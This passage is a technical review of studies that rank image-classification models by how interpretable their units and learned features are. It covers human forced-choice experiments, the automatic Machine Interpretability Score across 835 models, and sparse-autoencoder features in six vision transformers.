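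The correct query image therefore activates the unit more strongly than 99.98% of ImageNet images do, and the other query image is equally extreme at the low end. Zimmermann and colleagues deliberately made the task this easy. When they later used less extreme query images for two of the models, people did much worse.

To treat each model fairly, Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted how they generated the synthetic reference images for each unit. Earlier studies had tuned feature visualization for GoogLeNet, and the same settings worked poorly elsewhere, sometimes even for another unit in the same layer. The researchers made the images in each batch as different from one another as possible while ensuring that each one activated the unit at least as strongly as the best natural image. They left out the two vision transformers because they found no convincing way to generate these images for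 them.

### Models, units and responses

The nine models allow several comparisons:

| What changes | Models |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | from GoogLeNet (6.8 million) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Width or depth | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| Type of building block | ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B |
| Training data and task | ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50; ViT-B and CLIP ViT-B |
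| Resistance to adversarial examples | ResNet-50 and robust ResNet-50 |

The researchers planned to test 84 randomly chosen units in each model and to collect 30 responses per unit. Each combination of a model and a type of reference image therefore needed 2,520 responses, or 63 participants with 40 trials each. No participant saw the same unit twice. Three people answered each trial, so a unit's 30 responses came from ten different trials, and a single confusing photograph could not decide its score. The published dataset covers 767 units, slightly more than the 756 planned for the nine models.

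Online participants are sometimes distracted or click at random to finish quickly, so the researchers admitted only people who had completed at least 2,000 tasks on the platform, with an approval rate of 99% or more. Participants first had to solve some practice trials. The researchers then mixed five trials with obvious answers in with the 40 real ones and excluded anyone who got more than one of the five wrong. They also excluded people who read the instructions in less than 15 seconds, finished the whole task in less than 135 seconds, or chose the same position on the screen more than 90% of the time.

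More than 1,900 people completed 133,310 trials. The researchers discarded 57,310 of these responses (43%) after the checks, leaving 76,000. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, 10,570 of the rejected responses failed only because the person had already taken part. They kept recruiting until each group had 63 participants who passed, so the exclusions did not leave some models with less data than others. Because of the exclusions, however, the scores describe people who pay attention.

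### The results for the nine models

With natural exemplars, participants were right in about 80% of trials for every model. Nine models give 36 pairs to compare, enough that some differences will look significant by chance. Zimmermann and colleagues corrected for this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. After the correction, most of the differences between models were not significant.

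No model did better than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest of the nine. That includes ResNet and DenseNet, the top two designs in network dissection. ConvNeXt and ViT, the newest designs, scored lower than GoogLeNet.

More training data did not help either. The CLIP versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B were trained on over 300 times as many images as ImageNet contains, but their units were no easier to predict on average than those of the standard versions. The CLIP versions also had a different training task, which could have cancelled out a benefit from more data, but the results contain no evidence of this.

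Accuracy also did not predict the interpretability scores measured with natural exemplars. The models classify between about 60% and 85% of ImageNet's test images correctly, while their interpretability scores lie in a much narrower range.

Feature visualizations were less helpful than natural exemplars for every model the researchers tested with both. They also ranked the models somewhat differently, with more accurate models tending to score lower. The units that people predicted well with one type of reference image were often not the ones they predicted well with the other. Scores with the two types correlated moderately in a few models, but there was no general trend. A unit's score therefore depends on the kind of explanation people see as well as on the unit itself.

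Researchers had argued that feature visualization should work better on models trained to resist adversarial examples. An image optimized for an ordinary network may contain patterns that strongly activate the unit but look like noise to people. A robust network responds less to such patterns, so its images should be cleaner. The results for ResNet-50 support this idea. With feature visualizations, people did significantly better on the robust version than on the standard one, and better than on every other model except GoogLeNet.

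The robust model had no such lead with natural exemplars, so robust training seems to have improved the synthetic images rather than made the units themselves easier to understand. Even for this model, natural exemplars were far more helpful than synthetic ones.

### "No practically relevant difference"

Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that there are no practically relevant differences between the models, which is a weaker claim than saying that the models are equally interpretable. They consider a difference practically relevant if it is at least 10 percentage points. For example, if people are right in 80% of trials for one model and 70% for another, they make 50% more mistakes on the second.

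The 10-point figure comes partly from a pilot study in which lab members compared GoogLeNet with the robust ResNet-50. The two models differed by 10 points on average, and the researchers judged that a difference this large would matter in practice. They then chose the number of units so that the main study would be likely to detect it. The study could still miss a smaller difference, so the lack of a significant result for a pair of models doesn't show that the two are equal.

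A difference can also be real but fall below the threshold, so the researchers can report both that ConvNeXt and ViT performed worse than GoogLeNet and that no difference was practically relevant. Whether 10 points is the right threshold depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a model for its easily understood units could reasonably ignore a difference of 4 points, but someone testing whether a design change has any effect on units could not.

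The paper's abstract goes further and suggests that modern models sacrifice interpretability for accuracy, but the evidence for this is fairly thin. Interpretability scores fell as accuracy rose only when people used feature visualizations, and those results don't include the vision transformers. With natural exemplars, the more useful of the two explanations, accuracy and interpretability showed no relationship. The safer conclusion is that the newer models were no more interpretable than the older ones.

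### Why scale was expected to help

The researchers had hoped for the opposite result, partly because models trained on more data make decisions more like people do, so their units might also be easier to understand.

Zimmermann and colleagues compared the interpretability of models' units with their ranking on a benchmark of how closely models' decisions match humans'. Models with more human-like decisions did not have more interpretable units. The rotation experiments by Bau and colleagues help explain how this is possible, since two networks can agree with people equally often even if only one has interpretable units.

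The second reason was that larger models have more units and so less need for superposition. The study didn't measure superposition directly, so we cannot tell where this argument fails. Larger models may use their extra units to represent more features instead of separating the ones that smaller models already represent. Or they may have less superposition, but the difference is too small for people to notice.

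The range of model sizes also limits what we can conclude from the study about scale. ConvNeXt-B has about 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet, but by 2023 there was a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, roughly 250 times as many as ConvNeXt-B. Its developers had not released it, so Zimmermann and colleagues could not test it. They doubted that such models would change the result much, because the nine they tested showed no upward trend.

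### A dataset of human responses

The researchers published the responses as a dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), or IMI. The first version, from July 2023, had over 120,000 responses, and it later grew to over 130,000. Each entry records which image the person chose, how confident they were and how long they took. The dataset also includes the query and reference images, as well as the responses that failed the quality checks, which other researchers can use for development.

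The study's dataset of human responses is mainly meant to help researchers predict a unit's score without asking people. The study cost about 12,000 US dollars, mostly in payments to participants, and covered only a small sample of each model's units, whereas an automatic measure could cover all of them. Researchers might even use such a measure during training to make units more interpretable. Zimmermann and colleagues consider this necessary because scale alone doesn't make units more interpretable.

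Units differ a lot in how easy they are to understand, even within a single model, so there is variation for such a measure to predict. Zimmermann and colleagues first tested whether units are easier to understand when their activation is concentrated in one part of the image, since people might then spot the feature more easily. The correlations were weak, ranging from −0.24 to 0.14 across models. They then tested whether units that are active on fewer images, or in fewer places, are easier to understand because they respond to something more specific. Again they found no strong relationship, so a useful measure would have to consider what the images show as well as how the activations are distributed.

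## Extending the human ranking to 835 models with an automatic score

People taking the forced-choice test mostly look for the query image that resembles the strongly activating references. A program that estimates how similar two images look to people can make the same comparison. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), which is based on this comparison, and computes it for more than 70 million units in 835 models.

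### How the program answers a trial

The program receives the same reference and query images as a human participant. It uses DreamSim to measure how similar they are. DreamSim uses several vision networks to convert each image into a list of numbers, then computes the cosine similarity of two images' lists, which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. DreamSim's developers fine-tuned its networks to match people's judgements of which images look alike.

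Write *E*⁺ for the strongly activating references and *E*⁻ for the weakly activating ones. Write *q*⁺ for the correct query image and *q*⁻ for the other one. The similarity of a query to a set of references is its average similarity *f* to the nine images in the set:

*s*(*q*, *E*) = (1/9) Σ *f*(*q*, *e*).

For each query, the program then calculates how much closer it is to the strong references than to the weak ones:

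Δ₊ = *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)

Δ₋ = *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻).

The gap between these two numbers determines the probability of a correct answer:

*p* = σ(α · (Δ₊ − Δ₋)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability and maps 0 to 50%. A unit's MIS is the average of *p* over 20 trials with different images.

The constant α sets the program's confidence for a given gap and is the only number the researchers fitted to human data. Using a random 5% of the units from the nine-model human study, they chose α so that the program's scores cover about the same range as people's.

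They report α = 0.16, which cannot be a multiplier if the similarities are plain cosines. The gap would be at most 4, so multiplying it by 0.16 would limit *p* to 0.65, yet some units score 0.99. Dividing by 0.16 is consistent with the published scores, so the following example does that.

Take the earlier trial about a unit that responds to horizontal stripes, with a flight of stairs and a balloon as the queries, and suppose the average similarities are as follows:

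| Query | To the strong references | To the weak references | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs (correct) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Balloon | 0.28 | 0.36 | −0.08 |

The gap is 0.20 − (−0.08) = 0.28. Dividing by 0.16 gives 1.75, and σ(1.75) is about 0.85, so the program has about an 85% chance of choosing the stairs.

Scoring a whole model takes less than an hour on average on one GPU, and most of that time is spent finding which ImageNet images activate each unit. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that a human study of the same size would cost more than a billion US dollars.

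### Does the score match people's answers?

The researchers first compared the score with the existing human responses. The model averages correlate almost perfectly (Pearson 0.98, Spearman 0.94). The comparison has 14 data points for nine models, because two of the models appear several times under different test conditions. People had scored about 80% on all nine models in the standard test and much lower when the query images were less extreme, so part of the correlation probably reflects the difference between easy and hard tests rather than differences between models.

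The more demanding check is the correlation across individual units, which is 0.80. Human scores are noisy because each rests on about 30 responses. If people's true success rate for a unit is 80%, its measured score will typically be off by about 7 percentage points. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate from simulations that this noise limits the correlation to about 0.82, so the automatic score does nearly as well as the noise allows.

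They also tried two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS. Both matched the human scores as well as DreamSim did across models, but across units the correlation was only about 0.5 with LPIPS and 0.7 with DISTS. A measure can therefore reproduce the averages for these models while being fairly poor at predicting which units people understand.

The researchers then made predictions about units that were not in the human study. They chose the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring of these units in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and recruited 236 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The high-scoring units averaged an MIS of 0.99 in both models, while the low-scoring ones averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50.

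People did best on high-scoring units, worst on low-scoring ones, and in between on the randomly chosen units from the earlier study. Their success rates were also close to the predicted values. The correlation across the new units was 0.85, although choosing units from the two extremes tends to raise a correlation. The experiment is better described as a successful prediction than as causal, the term Zimmermann and colleagues use, because they selected units without altering them. The prediction is a strong one because they calculated the scores before anyone answered a trial.

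The score depends on which reference images the program receives. The survey uses natural exemplars, but the score still matched the human averages well (Pearson 0.95) with feature visualizations and the same α.

### The ranking of 835 models

The survey covers the nine models from the human study, another robust ResNet-50 and 825 models from timm, a widely used library of vision models. They differ in design and training data, but at least the last stage of their training used ImageNet. The researchers left out each model's first and last layers and any units whose activation barely changes between images. They also counted the outputs of normalization layers as units.

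The average scores range from about 0.80 to 0.91. They change quickly at the two ends of the ranking and only slowly in the long middle. GoogLeNet comes first. The order of the nine earlier models is

GoogLeNet > CLIP ResNet-50 > ResNet-50 > WideResNet-50 > robust ResNet-50 > DenseNet-201 > ViT-B > ConvNeXt-B > CLIP ViT-B.

The 835 models also include versions of VGG-16, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, three designs that network dissection ranked above GoogLeNet. The disagreement between the two methods is therefore not due to the human study testing other members of these model families.

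By the human study's standard of 10 percentage points, only models near opposite ends of the ranking differ enough to matter. Using less extreme query images, from the 2nd and 98th percentiles of a unit's activations, lowers the scores and changes part of the order. Of the nine models, GoogLeNet still scores highest and the two transformers and ConvNeXt-B still score lowest, but the standard ResNet-50 drops from third to sixth.

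### The tail of very hard units

Models differ mostly in their worst units. In nearly every model, the best 5% of units score about 0.95 or more. The 5th-percentile score varies much more between models and tends to be higher in models with a higher average score.

Zimmermann and colleagues looked at the full distribution of scores in 15 models, five each with a small, average and large spread between units. In the first two groups, most units score high and a thin tail extends downwards. In the models with the largest spread, the scores form two clusters. The larger cluster resembles the distribution in the other models, and the smaller lies just above 0.5, where the program does little better than chance.

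Such a cluster can have a large effect on a model's average score. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary units score 0.90 on average and hard units 0.55. A model without hard units then averages 0.90, while one with 29% hard units averages about 0.80. This difference of 0.10 is almost the whole range of the ranking, even though the ordinary units in the two models are equally easy to understand.

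The four models with the largest spread are three versions of ResMLP and one of GMixer, networks that use neither convolution nor attention. The researchers show one very hard unit from each, and three of these units come from layers that mix information between image patches. It isn't obvious that a single output of such a layer should represent a visual feature, so some of the hard units may reflect what the survey counted as a unit more than how confusing the model is.

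*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) links the tail to superposition. This is plausible because a unit that carries several features would have mixed reference images, but the survey did not measure superposition.

### More accurate models score lower

The human study found no relationship between accuracy and interpretability with natural exemplars. Across 835 models, the two have a moderate negative correlation. The paper gives slightly different values for Pearson's coefficient in different places, between −0.50 and −0.54, so accuracy accounts for roughly 25% to 30% of the variation in scores. There is no such trend with the resolution of a model's input images.

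The correlation doesn't mean that accuracy requires unintelligible units. The researchers list the models that no other model beats on both measures, and these are some of them:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average MIS |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalization | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 Small, a vision transformer | 85.7% | 0.890 |
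| CAFormer-B36, which combines convolution and attention | 88.1% | 0.864 |

This ResNet-50 is 12 percentage points more accurate than GoogLeNet, but its score is less than one point lower. The drop in score becomes noticeable only among the most accurate models, and even there it is about four points.

Many of the 835 models are also closely related, such as ResNet-50s trained with different recipes, and the most accurate ones tend to be newer designs with other kinds of layers. We therefore cannot tell whether lower scores go with accuracy itself or with something else the newer designs share. Colin and colleagues tested people on six vision transformers with a different method and found no significant correlation between interpretability and accuracy. But with only six models, a correlation of −0.5 would not be significant.

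### Scores during training

Zimmermann and colleagues trained a single ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images, and calculated the scores after each one. The average score was already above 0.5 before training. Example images suggest that many units in the untrained network respond to colour, which makes their top images look alike. A score above 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that a unit has learned anything.

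After the first epoch the average jumped to about 0.93, mainly because of the later layers. It then declined for the rest of training while accuracy kept rising. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, which help a little with many classes. For example, blue makes a fish more likely. The network would later replace these with more complicated features that are harder for people to recognize. The images for units whose scores fell sharply fit this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis based on one training run.

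Network dissection showed the opposite trend in Bau and colleagues' AlexNet, which detected more than twice as many concepts late in training as early on. The two networks differ in design and training data, but the contrast makes sense. If a network already has a unit that responds to blue, ten more would be very easy to predict but wouldn't raise the count of unique detectors. A unit that comes to detect beds adds a concept, even if people find it harder to predict.

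### Position and width of layers

Scores also vary within a model. They start high, fall over the first fifth of the network, rise steadily until the last tenth, and then drop again. Convolutional and linear layers score somewhat higher than normalization layers.

Wider layers also tend to score higher, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. The researchers measured width relative to other layers of the same type in the same network. They take the result as a hint that engineers could make models more interpretable by widening layers rather than adding more of them.

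The evidence for both trends looks stronger in averages than in individual layers. For convolutional and linear layers, the Pearson correlations are:

| Property of the layer | After averaging layers in groups | Individual layers |
|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | 0.85 (30 groups) | 0.38 |
| Relative width | 0.94 (5 groups) | 0.26 |

Averaging removes most of the variation between layers of similar depth or width. With a correlation of 0.26, width accounts for only about 7% of the variation between individual layers. Width and depth may also be correlated, as Zimmermann and colleagues point out, so part of the effect of width could come from a layer's position. Training the same network at several widths would test this directly.

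### Flaws the score could inherit

The program and people are given the same test, so agreement between their answers cannot reveal a fault in it. One such fault is that participants can answer correctly by elimination. Suppose the stairs in the example had been equally similar to both sets of references, and the balloon had been closer to the weak ones by 0.28. The gap would be the same, so *p* would still be 0.85, even though the program had detected no link between the stairs and the striped images. Colin and colleagues found that people also benefit from such shortcuts, and more so for one model than for another. The score very likely shares this bias, which would count as a success in the validation.

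The similarity network could add its own bias. If a model groups images much as DreamSim does, DreamSim will rate the top images of the model's units as similar, whether or not people would. The available checks show little sign of this. LPIPS uses AlexNet and DISTS uses VGG-16, yet both reproduce the human averages. DreamSim uses networks with CLIP-style training, but CLIP models have no consistent advantage. CLIP ResNet-50 ranks second among the nine, and CLIP ViT-B ranks last.

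These checks all rely on the nine models for which human responses exist. For the other 826, including the unusual designs with many very hard units, the ranking depends on DreamSim alone. Testing people on a few dozen units from the models at the bottom would show whether those units are as hard as they seem. Zimmermann and colleagues also warn that training models to maximize the score could produce high-scoring models whose workings people still don't understand.

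### A comparison without a forced choice

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, avoid the problem of elimination by using no weakly activating images. They collect images that strongly activate a unit, crop them to the part that matters, and use a CLIP-type network to represent each crop as a list of numbers. A unit's clarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of its images. They measure how polysemantic a unit is by dividing its images into two clusters and calculating how much the clusters differ in meaning. In studies with more than 218 participants, the correlation between such measures and people's judgements was above 0.74.

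Dreyer and colleagues compared the penultimate layers of several ImageNet models. ResNets had clearer units than vision transformers, which agrees with the MIS ranking of the nine models. They suggest that this is because ResNets set negative activations to zero, whereas transformers often use functions that make it easier to mix features across units. The narrow ResNet-18 had more polysemantic units, as one would expect if too few units have to represent many features.

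The two studies disagree about how accuracy and training relate to interpretability. Dreyer and colleagues found lower interpretability in smaller, less accurate convolutional networks. They also found clearer units in a ResNet-50 that was trained longer and was more accurate than the standard version. In the MIS survey, more accurate models tended to score lower, and the ResNet-50's scores fell as training went on. The choice of layer does not obviously explain the disagreement, because the last convolutional layer was among those whose scores fell most. But Dreyer and colleagues compared two finished networks with different training recipes, while Zimmermann and colleagues followed one network from its first epoch, when its units were unusually simple.

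## The case for comparing learned features instead of single units

All the rankings so far score a model's units. Researchers at ELLIS Alicante in Spain and Brown University in the United States argue that this is unfair to some models. If a model spreads its features across shared units, the units will look confusing even when the features are easy to understand. This sharing, called superposition, may also affect some models more than others, in which case a ranking by units partly measures how much the units mix features.

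A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose people are right in 90% of trials for units that carry one feature and in 60% for units that mix several. A model with 10% mixed units then scores 87%, while a model with 50% scores 75%. This 12-point gap exceeds the 10 points that Zimmermann and colleagues consider practically relevant, although the two models' features are equally clear. Even if people were right in 95% of trials for the second model's unmixed units, that model would still score only about 78%.

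Whether this is unfair depends on the purpose. If someone plans to inspect a model unit by unit, they will encounter the mixed units, so those should count against the model. But someone who wants to know what the model represents can look for better directions first, and then the mixing may not matter.

Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their 2023 study assumes that features correspond to single units. They argue that this assumption cannot be entirely wrong, because people did better than chance, but concede that networks might also encode features in other ways.

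### What the rotation experiment leaves open

The best evidence for examining single units is the rotation experiment. When Bau and colleagues replaced a layer's units with random mixtures of those units, the layer lost 80% of its unique detectors, which shows that training aligns concepts with the units.

But the alignment could be partial, with units more interpretable than random directions but less interpretable than the best ones. In the layer described earlier, unit 1 = 2*w* + *s* and unit 2 = *w* + 2*s*, where *w* stands for wheels and *s* for snouts. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives one direction proportional to *w* + *s* and another proportional to *s* − *w*, and both depend on the two features equally. The original units are better, since each responds twice as strongly to one feature as to the other. However, the combination 2 × unit 1 − unit 2 equals 3*w*, which responds to wheels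 alone.

*Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) makes a similar point about the rotation result. It accepts that units are more interpretable than a random basis, but cites other findings that networks encode a single concept across several neurons. To test whether this matters to people, researchers need to compare units with directions found by deliberate search.

### Units against dictionary directions

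Colin, Goetschalckx, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs distributed representations*, made this comparison using dictionary learning, which looks for a set of directions that add up to a layer's activations. Their method, CRAFT, arranges the activations in a table *A* with one row per image and one column per unit, and approximates it as

*A* ≈ *U* × *W*.

Each row of *W* is a direction, and *U* gives the strength of every direction in every image. Neither *U* nor *W* can contain negative numbers, so directions can add up but not cancel out. This tends to leave many entries at or near zero.

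In the two-unit layer, an image with only a wheel gives the activations (2, 1), and an image with only a snout gives (1, 2). The method can recover these two directions from a collection of such images. The images that score highest on the direction (2, 1) show wheels, whereas the images that activate unit 1 most would include some snouts.

The researchers started with 80 units from 43 layers of ResNet-50, nearly all of them units from the 2023 human study or their equivalents in the next layer. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activate it most, learned ten directions from those images and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. A direction chosen at random might have captured only noise. Choosing the direction that matters most to the network's output would have been unfair, because nobody had chosen the units that way.

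Each participant saw either units or dictionary directions and answered 40 forced-choice trials. The first experiment used the standard test, in which people can sometimes answer from the subject matter alone, for example when one set of reference images shows animals and the other doesn't. The second experiment made this harder. For each trial, the researchers searched the 400 most weakly activating images for nine from the same ImageNet classes as the strongly activating references, and used broader categories when they found too few.

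The first version of the study had 560 participants, and its third experiment combined natural exemplars with feature visualizations. In a later revision, the researchers recruited 481 people, of whom 392 passed the checks, and used the third experiment to repeat the second one on VGG-16. The revised results are as follows:

| Experiment | Model | Correct with units | Correct with dictionary directions |
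|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Matched image classes | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Matched image classes | VGG-16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did significantly better with dictionary directions in all three experiments. With matched classes, they made over a third fewer mistakes on ResNet-50. But each difference is below 10 points, so none would count as practically relevant by the 2023 study's standard.

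On ResNet-50, the advantage of directions over units was larger with matched classes than in the standard test, possibly because subject matter had helped people more with units than with directions. However, the two experiments had different participants, and after looking through the trials, the researchers judged that matching classes had only partly controlled for subject matter.

Dictionary directions also became easier to understand in deeper layers, with a correlation between score and relative depth of 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG-16. The correlations for units were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Units may therefore be an especially poor choice in the late layers, where network dissection compares models.

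An easily understood direction is of little use if the network hardly relies on it. The researchers tested this reliance by removing each direction's contribution and measuring how far the network's score for the image's class fell. In the first version of the paper, they concluded that the networks rely significantly more on dictionary directions than on units. In the revision, they reported no significant difference in ResNet-50 and a slightly larger effect of dictionary directions in VGG-16.

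Part of the advantage may come simply from grouping similar images. People score higher on the forced-choice test when the images in a set look alike, and dictionary learning splits a unit's top images into groups with similar activations. Almost any sensible grouping would probably raise the score somewhat. The results show that people find the groups easier to recognize, but not that the network uses exactly these ten directions.

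### Does the basis change which model leads?

The revised study also compares the two networks with each other, which tests the objection to unit-based rankings more directly. The researchers first measured how closely each dictionary direction lines up with a single unit. For a direction **x** with *n* weights, one per unit, they calculated

*H*(**x**) = (√*n* − ‖**x**‖₁ / ‖**x**‖₂) / (√*n* − 1),

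where ‖**x**‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values and ‖**x**‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is 1 if a single unit has all the weight and 0 if all units have equal weight. With four units, the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59.

The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16, so ResNet-50 spreads its directions across more units. The researchers interpret this as a sign of greater superposition. This is only indirect evidence, because directions can be misaligned with the units even in a layer with fewer features than dimensions.

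People did about equally well on the two networks with single units (76.2% for ResNet-50 and 77.1% for VGG-16), but did better on ResNet-50 with dictionary directions (85.1% to 81.5%). VGG-16 had scored higher on the Machine Interpretability Score, which uses units (89.3% to 87.4%). These results would be expected if ResNet-50 has clearer features but mixes them more within single units.

The evidence for this is suggestive rather than strong. The *p*-value of 0.016 for ResNet-50's lead comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. The change in the gap between the networks when the basis changes is more relevant. It is 4.5 points, or roughly two standard errors as estimated from the reported test statistics. *Local vs distributed representations* also lists as limitations that it compares only two networks and that it takes the directions from the top images of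 selected units instead of a whole layer.

### Six vision transformers

Colin and colleagues (2026) learned features from whole layers and compared more models, all six of them vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which are trained on very large collections for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text. ViT-S is smaller than the other five, which are all the same size.

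The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for each model on its last-layer activations for 1.28 million ImageNet images. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates the activations for each image patch as a sum of learned directions, called features. Each autoencoder had ten times as many features as the layer had dimensions (7,680 for models the size of ViT-B) but used only 38 for any one patch. If superposition mixes many sparse features together, this restriction should help separate them.

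The 2023 study drew units at random. Colin and colleagues instead chose features using the same 559 images for every model, one from each of the broader categories behind the ImageNet classes. They trained a linear classifier on each model's activations and, for each image, selected the three features that mattered most to the classifier's decision, excluding features active on more than 10% of patches. This gave 1,677 image-feature pairs per model, with the number of distinct features ranging from 545 (CLIP) to 1,305 (ViT-B). The scores therefore apply to features that matter for recognizing ImageNet objects and may not hold for a model's other features.

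The researchers collected only a few responses for most features because they had found in a pilot study that testing more features gave a more stable model average than testing each one more thoroughly.

Participants saw a synthetic image for the feature, nine natural images that strongly activate it, and heatmaps showing where the feature is active in those images. Colin and colleagues left out weakly activating images and did not ask participants to choose between a pair of images, because they wanted to prevent answers by elimination, which a control experiment had shown to be a problem in the forced-choice test.

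### Clicking on a feature and describing it

In the clicking task, participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to be active. The researchers compared each click with a heatmap from RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image and records how the feature's activation changes.

The score depends on how the clicked spot ranks among all the pixels of the heatmap. Write *p* for the share of pixels with a value no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and *m* for the share with a value no higher than the heatmap's average. The score is

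*s* = 0.5 × *p* / *m* if *p* is below *m*,

*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*) otherwise.

A click on a spot of average strength scores 0.5, and a click on the strongest spot scores 1. If the average strength is at the 70th percentile and the clicked spot is at the 91st, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.85.

In other trials, which made up the description task, participants described the feature in one sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers tested about 300 features per model. They measured each description's plausibility by using CLIP to compare it with crops from the nine images, centred on the spots where the feature is most active. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, compared with an average of 0.19 for unrelated descriptions and images. The researchers also measured agreement, or how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

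About 440 people took part, and 377 passed the quality checks. They gave about 13,400 responses:

| Model | Training | Clicking (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
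| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scores higher than every foundation model on clicking, plausibility and agreement. The three measures produce similar rankings of the models, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.84. Confidence predicts the other scores poorly. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it scores lowest on clicking and agreement.

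The researchers checked whether the plausibility scores depend on CLIP, which is used to compute the scores and is also one of the models being scored. They repeated the scoring with six other image-text models. Each time, ViT-B ranked first and SigLIP last among the five models of equal size, even when SigLIP was used to compute the scores.

The click scores are more sensitive to the choice of heatmap method. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks using heatmaps from a second method, HSIC, ViT-B still came first with 73.8%, but its lead over DINOv3 (72.4%) shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. CLIP came third with 72.2%, and ViT-S (69.2%) dropped from second to fourth. The low scores of DINOv2 and SigLIP depend less on the method.

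### How much depends on the autoencoder

Comparing learned features avoids the assumption that single units are the right directions, but the features depend on the method used to find them. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random start and counted how many of the original features had a reasonably close match in it. The share was 84% for DINOv2 but only about half for CLIP and DINOv3. Even so, restricting the comparison to matched features changed no model's click score by more than 3.3 points and left both supervised models ahead.

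The autoencoders also leave out part of what the models represent, reproducing about 72% of the variation in ViT-B's activations and 90% in SigLIP's. Colin and colleagues argue that this loss cannot explain the foundation models' lower scores, because those models' activations are reconstructed better. They also point out that ViT-S and ViT-B have nearly identical reconstruction quality but differ by 5.7 points in clicking.

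Differences in reconstruction quality may also explain the click scores. The three models with the worst reconstructions have the three highest click scores, and the rank correlation between reconstruction quality and click score across all six models is about −0.77. The autoencoder may capture the easily understood part of ViT-B and miss a more confusing remainder, while capturing more of the confusing part of SigLIP. Comparing the models at equal reconstruction quality would test this.

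### Locality and broad categories

Two properties of the models correlate with high scores. One is locality, which measures how concentrated a feature's heatmap is. The researchers calculated it with the formula for *H* above, using the heatmap's pixel values instead of unit weights. Across the six models, its correlation is 0.91 with clicking, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. The researchers suggest that people have something definite to look at when a feature is active on one part of an object, but have to guess what the active regions share when it is active across much of a scene.

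The other property is agreement with people about broad categories. To test this, researchers ask people to pick the odd one out of three images and check how often a model's activations lead to the same choice. Coarse-grained tests show very different things, such as a buffalo, a spider and grass. Fine-grained tests show more similar things, such as two species of butterfly.

Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, list the results alongside the models' accuracy. The click scores come from 228 participants:

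| Model | Clicking (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Fine-grained agreement (%) | Coarse-grained agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 78.2 | 85.2 | 47.5 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 78.9 | 83.9 | 50.6 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 41.9 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 43.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 78.2 | 83.5 | 50.7 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 80.0 | 85.1 | 40.8 |

The correlation with clicking is 0.84 for coarse-grained agreement and −0.41 for fine-grained agreement, the latter not significant. On a second dataset, the correlation for coarse-grained agreement is 0.71, which is also not significant.

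Six models are very few for this kind of analysis. The main text of the six-transformer study reports more than two dozen correlations, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. They are labelled as Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the models, but six untied values cannot produce a Spearman coefficient of 0.91 or 0.99. The figures in the table reproduce the 0.84 correlation between coarse-grained agreement and clicking as an ordinary Pearson correlation. When calculated from the order alone, it falls to 0.77 and is no longer significant.

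The two properties may also overlap, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that six models are too few to separate them. In an earlier abstract, they wrote that locality and coarse-grained agreement "can" close the gap between foundation models and supervised models, but later changed "can" to "might".

### Is the link with locality real?

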